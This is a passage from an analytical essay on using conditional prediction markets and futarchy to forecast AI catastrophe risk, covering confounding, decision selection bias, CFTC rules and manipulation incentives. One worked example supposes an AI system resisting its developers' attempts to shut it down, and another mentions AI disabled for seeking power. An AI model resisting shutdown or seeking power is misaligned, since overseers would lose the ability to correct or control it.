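A larger b doesn't solve the problem of waiting, because it multiplies the trader's profit and stake equally and leaves the rate of return unchanged. If the wait is ten years and the condition has a 40% chance of being met, a trader who puts the probability at 10% has no profitable trade at prices between about 5% and 59%. A market that opened at 50% would stay there however large the subsidy. For distant questions, the sponsor should pay interest on traders' stakes before increasing b.

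In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests subsidizing the markets that judge proposals with roughly a third of the value those proposals add. Markets that decide which proposals go ahead should also attract people who want to influence the result, and others who hope to profit by trading against them. Hanson prefers a subsidy to relying on these traders, and would make it especially large just before the prices are read, so that traders reveal what they know in time. If trades counted only when a decision was made at random, say one time in a hundred, the subsidy would have to be a hundred times as large to give traders the same incentive.

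### Forecasts that need no stake

People who make scored forecasts don't put up any money, so waiting for the result doesn't cost them money. There is therefore no range of community forecasts at which it makes sense for them to stay out.

The expected reward for working out the right answer still shrinks as q, the chance that the condition is met, falls. Under the plain logarithmic rule, a forecaster who replaces a guess of 30% with a correct 10% gains 0.116 points on average if the condition is met. After accounting for the chance that it isn't met, the expected gain is 0.047 points when q is 40% and 0.006 when q is 5%.

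Metaculus users have argued about how much this matters. One said the site's culture is to enter what you believe, and that bad incentives caused noticeable trouble only on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters, and not often even there. Forecasting a long shot takes about a minute, since nobody expects to update it. The other side replied that someone could still enter a false number to make Metaculus appear to support their view, and would lose almost nothing on a long-shot condition. Both may be right, but even honest people can give careless answers if they spend only a minute on each, and careless answers are a poor basis for estimating extinction risk.

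A sponsor could also pay good forecasters for their time, so their reward wouldn't depend on AGI arriving. In a discussion of prizes for forecasts that nobody would judge until after AGI, one participant gave less than a 4% chance that such a contest would add more than $1 million of value compared with paying some smart people for their best opinions, though this is only one person's guess.

### How much people trade on AI

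Conditional markets on AI have very few traders. The busiest one on SB 1047 had 36. Real-money contracts on the conditions themselves are also small. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* and *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* track two such contracts on Polymarket. Struct also has figures for an expired contract, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The oldest figure is from Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, which ran to the end of 2025.

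| Contract | Date of figures | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI by end of 2025 (Polymarket) | After expiry | $358,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | $78,000 | 504 |
| US enacts an AI safety bill by end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | $96,465 | 597 |
| AI regulation becomes federal law by end of 2025 (Kalshi) | May 2025 | $65,897 | Not given |

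The total traded on each of the two 2026 contracts was less than a millionth of the face value that the whole industry traded in October 2026.

Traders do bet on AI. In June 2026, Polymarket had $1.82 million of volume on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month, and $3.15 million on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company. Those questions settle within weeks, based on published rankings or share prices.

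Volume counts every trade since a market opened, so it overstates how much money supports the current price. Struct lists $9,139 of liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, for the 2026 AGI contract and $13,492 for the AI safety bill. Someone who wanted to promote a message could probably move either price with a few thousand dollars. A joint contract on AGI and a catastrophe would need its own traders, and estimating the chance of catastrophe given AGI would then mean dividing one thinly traded contract's price by another's.

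### What American exchanges may list

On 4 December 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the exchanges, approved a new rule on which event contracts it may block. The rule replaces an earlier approach, under which the agency proposed in 2024 to ban whole categories. It covers contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and any similar activities the agency adds later (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The CFTC can review a contract in these categories for 90 days and block it if it is contrary to the public interest. If the agency issues no order in that time, the contract may stay. But it expects to find against contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war in the overwhelming majority of cases.

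The rule covers a contract only if one of these activities determines how it settles, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the rule, lists the enactment of laws among the subjects that would generally fall outside the rule. Contracts on whether Congress will pass an AI safety law or whether a company will announce AGI should therefore be acceptable.

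Contracts on catastrophe are harder to list. The June proposal also covers contracts with neutral wording that an act of war or terrorism could settle. For example, a contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro leaves office would count as involving assassination, because killing him would settle it. An exchange could avoid this by limiting the contract to permitted routes, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. The proposal counts cyberattacks as terrorism if they cause serious disruption, involve coercion and have a political or social link.

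Under that approach, the contract on an AI-caused disaster that kills a million people would need a review, since the disaster could be a war fought with AI weapons or an attack by terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen. The exchange could exclude war, terrorism and crime, leaving mainly accidents and AI systems that act on their own. This would make the contract easier to list, but its price would no longer reflect the risk of some disasters that governments most want to prevent.

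Contracts on indirect outcomes might work better. Under the CFTC proposal, a contract on the oil price does not involve war, even though wars affect oil prices, because a published price settles it. By the same logic, an exchange could probably list contracts on unemployment or a stock index, conditional on a new AI law. Policymakers could learn something from these about the law's economic effects, but little about the risk of extinction.

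If the CFTC did review a catastrophe contract, the exchange could argue that the contract's price provides useful information, which the CFTC weighs. It would also consider how easily people could manipulate the contract and how reliably the exchange could settle it. A thinly traded contract based on a disputed definition of AGI would be easy to manipulate and hard to settle reliably.

Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, which could make it easier to catch someone who moves the price of a thinly traded contract for publicity. When nobody can determine a contract's result, Kalshi, under its rules, chooses a fair division of the money between the two sides. A trader in an AGI contract there would have to estimate how Kalshi might divide the money, as well as whether AGI will arrive.

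## Why a price given a policy is not the effect of the policy

Suppose a market on an AI law has plenty of traders, clear rules and no fees, and its prices correctly give the chance of catastrophe as 6.7% if the law passes and 3.7% if it doesn't. The law might still halve the risk, but a legislator who took the difference between the prices to be the law's effect would vote against it.

The price with the law is P(catastrophe | law), the chance of catastrophe in the futures where the law passes, for whatever reason it passes. The legislator needs P(catastrophe | do(law)), the chance of catastrophe if someone made the law pass whatever the circumstances. Researchers who study causation write "do" to distinguish making something happen from learning that it happened. For example, seeing a barometer fall is a good reason to expect rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain.

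The two probabilities can differ whenever other people make the decision and the market only observes it.

### A good law that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance that alarming signs appear, such as an AI system resisting its developers' attempts to shut it down. Legislators pass the law with probability 80% if the signs appear and 20% if they don't. The law halves the risk in both cases.

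| | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, law | 24% | 10% |
| Signs, no law | 6% | 20% |
| No signs, law | 14% | 1% |
| No signs, no law | 56% | 2% |

The law passes in 38% of futures, so the two accurate prices are

P(catastrophe | law) = (0.24 × 10% + 0.14 × 1%) / 0.38 = 6.7%

P(catastrophe | no law) = (0.06 × 20% + 0.56 × 2%) / 0.62 = 3.7%.

Imposing the law would leave the chance of the signs at 30%, so the risk would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. If the law were blocked, the risk would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%. The law therefore reduces the risk by 3.7 percentage points, although the prices make it look as if the law raises it by 3.

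The reason is that 63% of the futures with the law also have the alarming signs, compared with 10% of the futures without it. The signs confound the comparison because they make both the law and a catastrophe more likely. Traders have no reason to correct for this, since anyone who sold the "law" contract at 3.7 cents, the risk of catastrophe if someone imposed the law regardless of the signs, would lose an average of 3 cents per contract when the law passed.

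The size of the error depends on how strongly legislators react to the signs. The law halves the risk in every row of this table.

| Chance the law passes with signs / without | Price with the law | Price without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 60% / 40% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| 67% / 33% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 80% / 20% | 6.7% | 3.7% |

Confounding can also make a law look more effective than it is. Suppose that careful and careless governments are equally likely, and that the risk is 3% under a careful government and 9% under a careless one because of everything else they do. If careful governments pass the law 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, the prices are 4.2% with the law and 7.8% without it, even if the law has no effect on the risk.

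### Other ways the prices can mislead

In reverse causation, the outcome causes the condition. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, emissions are more likely to rise in futures where it becomes law. A contract on whether AI will do $1 billion of damage by 2030, conditional on Congress passing an AI law by then, would have the same problem, because the damage might come first and prompt the law.

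A decision can also reveal something about the people making it. In 2022, a Manifold market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight combined this with the market prices for each event on its own to get 5.4% if NATO didn't. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably because a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other dangerous steps, such as sending tanks. That could produce the same two probabilities even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless.

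Governments may also pass a law only when they find that it works well. philh (2024), in *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, imagines a law that affects sales of Crocs shoes. The chance of high sales is 5% without the law. The law is equally likely to add 3 or 5 percentage points, and the president signs it only if a study finds that it would add 5. The market price of high sales given the law is therefore 10%, but passing the law without the study would bring the chance to 9% on average. Similarly, the market forecast for an AI law that passed only after promising trials would be better than the forecast for the same law passed without trials.

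### What happened with real prices

*Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes a conditional market on the 2004 American presidential election. In January of that year, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied that the Democrats would win 55% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards and 50% if they nominated John Kerry. The 55% doesn't show how Edwards would have done if the party had picked him because of these prices. He was well behind, with only a 15% chance of the nomination. To win it, he would probably have needed an excellent campaign or a shift in public opinion towards his message, and either would also have helped him in November.

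Nobody could test that, but the economists could check a similar inference from two ordinary prices. During 2004, American share prices tended to be higher when the prediction-market price of George W. Bush's re-election was higher. Taken at face value, the relationship implied that his re-election would raise the stock market by about 20%. Some of the relationship arose because economic news affected both prices. After a disappointing jobs report three weeks before the vote, the price of Bush's re-election fell by 1.5 points and share futures fell by about 0.5%.

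Election night gave a cleaner test, because the news was about who was winning and not about the economy. Leaked exit polls cut Bush's chance of winning from 55% to 30%, and shares fell by 1%, which implies that shares would be 4% higher with a certain Bush victory than with a certain defeat. As the real results came in, his chance rose from 30% to over 90% and shares rose by about 1.5%, which implies a difference of 2.5%. The earlier estimate, made without the election-night data, was therefore five to eight times too large.

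### The dispute over how much this matters

Hanson has discussed the problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias". His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's shares would be worth $100 under a new chief executive. Under the current one they would be worth either $80 or $110, with equal probability, and only the board knows which. Someone without the board's knowledge would do better to choose dismissal, since keeping the current chief executive gives an average of $95. But the board will keep the current one only in the $110 case, so the shares trade at $110 if the chief executive stays and $100 if not. Lizka's *Summary and Takeaways* (2021) likewise notes that traders may take a decision to keep an unpopular chief executive as a sign that the board has learned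 something good.

Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, warned that prices meant only as advice can be seriously distorted if decision makers may know things that traders don't. The price then reflects the hidden information as well as the decision's effect.

In 2015 a LessWrong user, Anders_H, argued that the problem doesn't depend on anyone having secrets. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* imagines an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, with a market on whether North Korea will launch a nuclear attack on the United States. There are seven equally likely futures, and everyone knows what they are:

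| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2 futures, 1 with an attack | 2 futures, 1 with an attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 future, no attack | 2 futures, no attack |

The winner makes no difference to the risk of an attack in any of the seven futures. If someone imposed either candidate, the chance of an attack would be 2/7. But an attack happens in one of the three futures where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so accurate prices are 33% for Clinton and 25% for Bush. Voters who trusted these prices would choose Bush, even though choosing him wouldn't lower the risk.

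One reader found the example contrived and asked when people would learn whether Kim had fallen. Anders_H replied that traders bet, then learn this, and then the election takes place. Hanson described the same sequence in a 2025 reply to a second round of criticism from dynomight. He wrote that the bias arises when traders set a price, new information appears, and someone then uses that information to decide. The two sides therefore largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about how often it matters and how easily people can avoid it.

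Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* argues that decision selection bias rarely matters much. Hanson drew many possible relationships between the value of dismissing a chief executive and the value of keeping one, and the bias reversed the advice in few of them. Those cases have a board that knows both values and picks the higher. The argument gives little reassurance about prices on AI laws. Legislators may respond to alarm, which is a sign of high risk with or without the law. People also want these prices years before a vote, which leaves time for news that affects both the vote and the danger.

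As Hanson noted in his slides, the dispute also touches on an older one in philosophy, between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the future, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. According to *Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that decision markets follow the evidential theory. In the AI example, the law's passage is bad news because it suggests that the signs have appeared. A government that already knows about the signs learns nothing about them from its own vote, so under either theory it should compare 10% with 20% and pass the law.

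### Why the prices are still worth having

Some people need the observational probability. An emergency planner who can't influence whether the law passes and hasn't heard about the signs should raise the estimated risk from 4.9% to 6.7% after learning that it has passed. Anyone who is preparing for AGI by 2030 but can't hasten or delay it also needs the risk given that it arrives by then.

People who choose policies can use the prices as they would use an observational study. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all. Although the original comparison was a poor measure of the vitamin's effect, it was still a good reason to run the trials.

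Knowing the direction of the confounding can make a price much more informative. If prices were 4.5% with the AI law and 6.0% without it, and the only confounding was that alarm makes laws more likely, a reader could infer that the law reduces the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points. In the table above, where the law passes 60% of the time with signs and 40% without, the true reduction is 3.7 points. A higher price with the law than without it would be much harder to interpret, since either a harmful law or a good one passed in frightening times could produce it.

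### What an early arrival date signals

The Metaculus forecasts described earlier put the risk of existential catastrophe much higher if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives decades later. The difference is not necessarily how much a delay would reduce the risk.

But AGI that arrives early may do so because progress is unexpectedly fast or because companies or countries are racing. Both could make AGI more dangerous whatever the date. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the risks are as follows:

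| | Chance AGI is early | Risk if early | Risk if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 30% | 28% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 10% | 8% |

The price for early AGI is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. The price for late AGI is 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 8%, or 12%. The gap is 14 points, but delaying AGI would lower the probability by only 2 points, whether progress was fast or slow.

The error could go the other way. AGI might come early because developers found a simple method that happened to be easy to supervise, and the prices would then understate the value of a delay. A delay could, however, fix a lack of preparation, so if elifland is right that extra years of safety research make later AGI safer, part of the gap measures a real effect of delay.

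"Delay" also covers several actions. A worldwide pause that gave safety researchers five more years could reduce the risk, while a pause in one country might let a less careful rival catch up. The price given AGI in the 2030s averages over all the reasons it might arrive then, most of which probably don't involve a pause.

### Trading close to the decision

If traders know everything the decision makers know, the bias disappears. In the AI-law example, once the signs appear publicly, the prices become 10% with the law and 20% without it. If the time for signs passes without any, the prices become 1% and 2%. In both cases, they correctly show that the law halves the risk. Hanson therefore recommends announcing when the decision will be made, using prices from just before the decision, and letting people with inside information trade.

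Using later prices doesn't help when the relevant facts stay secret. If an AI company reports the signs only to the governor, the prices stay at 6.7% and 3.7% until the governor signs the bill.

A contract could rule out reverse causation by requiring the law to pass by the end of 2027 and counting only damage from 2028 onwards. Dynomight points out that the law and the damage could still share a cause. Suppose a billionaire buys a company and is rumoured to hate its chief executive. If the chief executive is then fired, traders may conclude that the rumour is true and that the billionaire will wreck the company. The shares would fall after the dismissal even if the chief executive was terrible at the job.

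### Adding the shared cause to the condition

A market can also price each combination of the law and the signs separately. Accurate prices for the four contracts would be 10%, 20%, 1% and 2%, as in the first table. A fifth contract, on the signs themselves, would be priced at 30%. Weighting the risks by that chance gives the correct answers, 3.7% if someone imposes the law and 7.4% if someone blocks it. The same method works in the North Korean example, where the chance of an attack is 1/2 under either president if Kim survives and zero if he doesn't.

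In practice, the contract on what happens if the signs appear and legislators still do nothing would have only a 6% chance of counting, so few people would have a reason to trade it. Covering five yes-or-no shared causes would require 64 contracts. Anders_H added that traders may disagree about which causes matter, and that expert opinion may change while the contracts are open.

Controlling for the wrong causes can also make the estimate worse. Dynomight warns that the list of causes must include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision affects. If an AI law works by preventing laboratory accidents, comparing only futures with the same number of accidents would hide its benefit.

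### Conditions that depend on chance

Confounding disappears if the condition is met at random, as in the row of the earlier table where the law passes half the time with or without the signs. Decision makers could arrange this by randomising, which the next section covers. Otherwise, a market has to rely on events that happen to be close to random.

Hanson has suggested contracts on an election that count only if the vote is extremely close, so that either candidate could easily have won. A version for AI policy would compare bills that pass by one or two votes with bills that fail by one or two. Most votes aren't that close, so most of these contracts would be void. A narrow result can also have effects of its own. Dynomight gives the example of a candidate who disputes close defeats, which could lead to riots that a clear result would have avoided.

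Another option is to find an outside event that changes the law's chances without otherwise affecting the danger. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest a set of contracts built around a scandal that ruins Edwards's main rival. For an AI law, the event might be the retirement through illness of a committee chair who opposes the bill. The effect of the law would be

(P(catastrophe | retirement) − P(catastrophe)) / (P(law | retirement) − P(law)).

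Suppose the retirement would add 20 points to the law's chance of passing, with or without the signs, raising it from 38% to 58% overall. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 4.86% to 4.12%. Dividing that change, −0.74 points, by 0.20 gives −3.7 points, the law's true effect. But the division again magnifies errors. If the catastrophe price given the retirement were wrong by half a cent, the answer would change by 2.5 points. The chair may also have been blocking other AI bills, in which case the result would include their effects too.

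### Which repairs suit AI

A conditional price is easiest to read as a policy's effect when the policy is a state AI law, because the text is fixed by the time the governor receives it and the governor has a deadline for signing. Prices conditional on SB 1047 could have been useful in the last days before Newsom's veto, because traders would have known nearly all the public facts that he knew. They would still have had to guess what he had heard in private briefings and what his signature would imply about California's later AI policy. Prices from years earlier, when nobody knew which incidents might lead to a law, would have been much less useful.

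The effect of a pause would be harder to infer from conditional prices. Governments would probably agree to an international moratorium only after a serious accident or secret intelligence about a dangerous system. A contract could include a public accident in its condition, but not intelligence that traders have never heard of. Prices in the final days before a treaty is signed would already reflect public news, but by then most governments would have made up their minds, and few people would trade on what happens if they refuse. A high price for catastrophe given a pause would therefore be weak evidence that pausing is dangerous.

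AGI's arrival has no decision date, so there is no last moment at which to read the price. Forecasters could include measurable causes in the condition, such as the growth of computing power or the number of leading developers, but both would only roughly measure a race. An earthquake that damaged a major chip factory would come closer to a random delay. Comparing the risk with and without such an earthquake would help estimate the effect of fewer chips for a few years, but a pause agreed by governments could affect laboratories quite differently.

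## Futarchy and decision markets, where prices choose the policy

Conditional prices can mislead because officials decide for reasons that traders have to guess. Futarchy would take the final choice away from officials. The government would commit in advance to adopt whichever policy has the higher price, in the hope that prices will then depend only on what each policy does.

### Hanson's procedure

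The procedure has five steps:

1. Voters, or the representatives they elect, agree on a measure of national welfare and a date on which officials will calculate it.
2. For each proposal, an exchange opens two markets in contracts that pay according to that measure. One counts only if the government adopts the proposal, and the other counts only if it doesn't.
3. At a time announced in advance, the exchange averages the prices in both markets over a short period.
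4. The government does whatever has the higher price, and the exchange voids all trades in the other market.
5. When the date arrives, officials calculate the measure and the exchange pays the traders whose market counted.

One common objection is that a country has many aims and can't reduce them to one number. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that anyone who wants to choose consistently has to rank outcomes on a single scale, so every other system of government faces the same problem.

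For AI, a lot depends on how that scale treats a catastrophe. Suppose Congress is considering a rule that companies need a licence to train the largest AI models. The welfare measure is average income in 2036, on a scale where today's income is 100, minus a penalty of L points if AI has caused a disaster that killed at least a million people. Traders expect the rule to lower income from 120 to 119 and the chance of a disaster from 5% to 3%. The prices are then

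with the rule: 119 − 0.03 × L

without the rule: 120 − 0.05 × L.

The rule wins if the penalty, L, is more than 50 points. With a penalty of 100, the prices are 116 with the rule and 115 without it, so Congress adopts the rule. With a penalty of 30, they are 118.1 and 118.5, so it doesn't. Traders supply the forecasts, but voters have to choose L, and people who agree on every forecast may still want different penalties.

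No penalty is large enough to make this work for extinction, because traders care only about futures in which they survive to collect. In those futures the rule costs a point of income, so traders would price the rule at 119, against 120 without it, even if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction.

A government could instead use a proxy that tends to correlate with the risk and that people will live to see. The conditional trees described earlier suggest candidates, such as whether developers have to disable an AI for seeking power. Contracts on these would also pay out sooner. But a law can improve a proxy without reducing the risk, for example by discouraging companies from reporting incidents.

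Another possible proxy is a later opinion. The exchange might pay traders according to the estimate of extinction risk that an expert panel gives in 2030, so traders would be forecasting the panel's estimate. *Carroll Mechanisms* discusses "self-resolving" markets, which pay people without anyone observing the outcome, and concludes that they reward honesty only if the participants share a common prior, meaning that they would all agree if they had seen the same evidence. This is a poor assumption for AI risk, because the sceptics and worriers whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together still disagreed almost as much after eight weeks of sharing evidence.

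### The two-coin test

Letting prices decide doesn't automatically remove decision selection bias. Dynomight made this argument with a thought experiment about two coins, and in 2025 Bolton Bailey, who proposed the linked shares described earlier, ran it as a pair of markets on Manifold. Hanson describes the rules. Coin A was an ordinary coin with a 60% chance of heads. Coin B was a trick coin that always landed on the same side, with a 59% chance that the side was heads. Bailey would reveal which side it was 24 hours before the markets closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price. That coin's contracts would pay $1 for heads and nothing for tails, and traders in the other market would get their money back.

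Everyone knew that A was slightly more likely to land heads. But before Bailey revealed B's type, B's contract traded at 90 cents.

Let M be the price of B's contract, and let k be the chance that traders get a refund if B is the always-tails coin. With probability 0.59, B always lands heads, so it wins the comparison and the contract pays $1. With probability 0.41 × k, B always lands tails and the buyer gets M back. Otherwise the buyer gets nothing. The buyer breaks even when

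M = 0.59 + 0.41 × k × M, which gives M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41k).

| Chance of a refund if B is the always-tails coin (k) | Price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59¢ |
| 4% | 60¢ |
| 50% | 74¢ |
| 84% | 90¢ |
| 100% | $1 |

If traders had been certain that A would win once they learned that B was a bad coin, B would have traded at $1. It actually traded at 90 cents, which fits a k of about 84%, perhaps because some traders worried that something would go wrong at the end. B's price is higher than A's when k is above about 4%, so even a small chance of a refund would reverse the order.

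Anyone who picked a coin from these early prices would have chosen the worse one. But the final choice was good because everyone knew B's type by then. Choosing B if it always lands heads, and A otherwise, gives heads 83.6% of the time (0.59 × 100% + 0.41 × 60%), compared with 60% for always choosing A.

Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the markets close. Each day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once and the coin with the higher price is flipped. If it is 2, everyone learns B's type. Any other number changes nothing. The markets are equally likely to close before or after traders learn B's type, so k is 50% and B's price is 74 cents. If the markets close first, B is flipped because its price is higher, even though its chance of heads is 59% and A's is 60%.

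That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if A had a 73% chance of heads, B's price would still be 74 cents, and the market would choose B, lowering the chance of heads by 14 points.

### Price, news, decision

Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased and that nobody should base a decision on them. He still blames the order in which the price, the news and the decision arrive, and he proposes the same remedies as before, which are to use prices from just before an announced decision and to let insiders trade. If someone who knew B's type could bet, B's price would move towards $1 or $0 before the choice.

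When nobody knows the decision time in advance, as in the daily draw, Hanson suggests running a separate market just before each possible decision, with A, B and waiting as the options. The prices for A and B would be 60 and 59 cents, because choosing either one now leaves no time for news. If there is an even chance of learning B's type before being forced to choose, waiting gives a 71.8% chance of heads (0.5 × 83.6% + 0.5 × 60%), so it would correctly have the highest price.

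This works for the coins, but it would be harder for an AI law. The price of waiting has to reflect everything a government might do later, so traders would have to forecast a long series of future markets. Each of those markets would also need its own traders and money, and contracts on AI attract few traders and little money. Allowing insiders to trade would let officials bet on their classified knowledge of AI systems. The method suits a single decision with a known date much better than a question such as when to pause AI development, which a government could reopen every week.

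### Dynomight's theorem

Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can fix the problem if it refunds traders when the price is low. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract, the market's final price is y, and the outcome is z. The trader's payout, f(x, y, z), can be any formula that equals x when y is below some threshold c.

Now compare two traders with these beliefs about a policy:

| | Trader 1 | Trader 2 |
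|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final price reaches the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the policy works, if it does | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the policy would work, if it does not | 60% | 10% |
| Overall chance that the policy would work | 70% | 45% |

The traders disagree only about cases that end in a refund. In the other cases, they agree on the probability of each combination of final price and outcome. They therefore expect the same average payment under any formula, and would pay the same price for the contract. Since one thinks the policy has a 70% chance of working and the other thinks 45%, no formula can make both of them bid what they believe.

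The first version of the proof assumed only that the two traders expect the same average outcome when the policy goes ahead. A reader pointed out that a formula could still treat them differently, so Dynomight strengthened the assumption to cover the whole range of prices and outcomes.

Another reader objected to the fixed threshold, because in futarchy a policy has to beat the price in the other market, and that price moves. Dynomight replied that the proof still works if the threshold varies and the payment depends on it. The reader agreed that this holds for a single market, but argued that futarchy only needs the better option to have the higher price, even if not every price matches traders' overall beliefs.

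The theorem doesn't settle that point. The daily draw shows that the worse option can win, but only because news may arrive between the price and the decision. When no news can arrive in between, a trader has good reason to find out what an option is worth before pushing it into first place. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, or 40% overall, and someone will flip it only if its contract ends above 50 cents. A trader who expects others to examine the coin can pay 55 cents, because if they find that it is the 20% coin, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. But if all the traders reason this way and nobody examines the coin, their purchases will cause the flip, and they will have paid 55 cents for a contract worth 40.

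Dynomight accepts that the last trader should bid honestly if they know nobody will trade after them, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second, leaving traders little time to learn from each other.

### Is futarchy parasitic?

The 2026 essay that calls futarchy parasitic on what it governs goes further, arguing that traders can create the bias themselves, without trick coins or secretive officials. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slightly more harm than good, but traders may believe that a market would approve something so wasteful only if the economy was strong.

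Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad, and that the statue costs 1 point. If the market approves it in 70% of good futures and 30% of bad ones, the prices are

with the statue: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 − 1 = 93

without it: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86.

The city builds the statue. A bailout that would help the economy could be rejected for the opposite reason, because traders take its approval as a sign that a crisis is coming. The essay calls these shared beliefs superstitions, and describes futarchy as parasitic because traders profit from betting on the state of the economy while the public suffers from the bad policies.

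But if the price with the statue is always higher, the market always approves the statue, so approval gives traders no information about the economy. The price with the statue should then be 89, one point below the average of 90. The statue can still win if traders believe that a rejection would signal disaster, which might hold the price without it at 80. Because the market never rejects the statue, that belief is never tested.

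The essay argues that no one can profit by correcting such a belief, but a trader with a lot of money could. The trader would buy "no statue" contracts until their price passed 89, which would cause the statue to be rejected and leave the trader with contracts worth 90, most of them bought for less. The trader would also have to be sure that other traders weren't acting on real bad news. The essay says the bias is worst when traders know little about the economy and shrinks when they know a lot. Forecasts of AI risk look closer to the case where traders know little.

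The essay's evidence from real markets is limited. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on how much interest various car features would attract if the company tested them with customers. Features with low or middling prices attracted less interest than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders took Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was better than they had thought, but ordinary over-optimism would produce the same pattern.

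### Forecasts that change what they predict

A market price can also affect the outcome without influencing the government's decision. Suppose AI companies will take costly precautions if the market price implies a risk of catastrophe above 10%. The risk is 4% with the precautions and 12% without them. A price above 10% therefore lowers the risk to 4%, while a price of 10% or less leaves it at 12%, so no published price can match the actual risk.

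Adding the companies' response to the condition solves part of this. Forecasts of 4% if they take precautions and 12% if they don't are both correct, regardless of what anyone publishes. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes "performative", and *Carroll Mechanisms* lists them as a problem similar to that of decision markets. In both, a forecaster who can influence which condition comes true may earn more by steering people towards one condition than by forecasting accurately.

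### Profiting from a bad decision

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company will invest in whichever has the better forecast and void the bets on the other.

| | Current forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

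The market rewards people for improving its forecasts. If the last expert to trade is honest, the solar forecast falls to 33% and the company chooses wind. The expert earns nothing, having done nothing to improve the wind forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an average of 0.22 points for correcting the solar forecast under the scoring rule in the example. The company then has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

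The expert's incentive to lie in this example comes entirely from voiding the bets on wind, because nobody will ever find out how wrong the wind forecast was. It doesn't come from a secret stake in solar power. Othman and Sandholm (2010) discovered the problem for a single expert. Chen, Kash and colleagues later proved, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, that no payment rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a decision market if some option has no chance of being chosen.

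The lie works only because nobody can trade after it. Under the same scoring rule, another trader who saw wind at 0% could expect to earn 0.32 points by restoring it to 40%, since the company would then choose wind and the correction would be scored. Closing the market at an unpredictable moment would make it harder for a liar to trade last, but it would bring back the uncertainty about timing that biased the two-coin prices.

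Some traders will also want a particular decision. An AI company that stands to lose billions of dollars from a law might gladly lose a few million betting against it. Voiding bets makes this even cheaper. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that trades on the rejected option have no financial consequences for anyone, so a company that pushed the law's price down far enough to stop it would get back everything it had staked in that market.

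The harm this does depends partly on what other traders know. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* finds that a market can often still reveal a trader's information if everyone knows for certain that the trader has an outside stake. The market becomes less reliable when people can't tell whether a large bet reflects information or an outside stake. An AI company's opposition to a law is usually public, but other traders might not know which account belongs to the company.

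### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues also found a way to restore honest incentives. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices are, and divides each payment by the chance of the option that was chosen. If option a has chance d and an expert's forecast for it would earn s, the expected payment from that option is

d × (s / d) = s.

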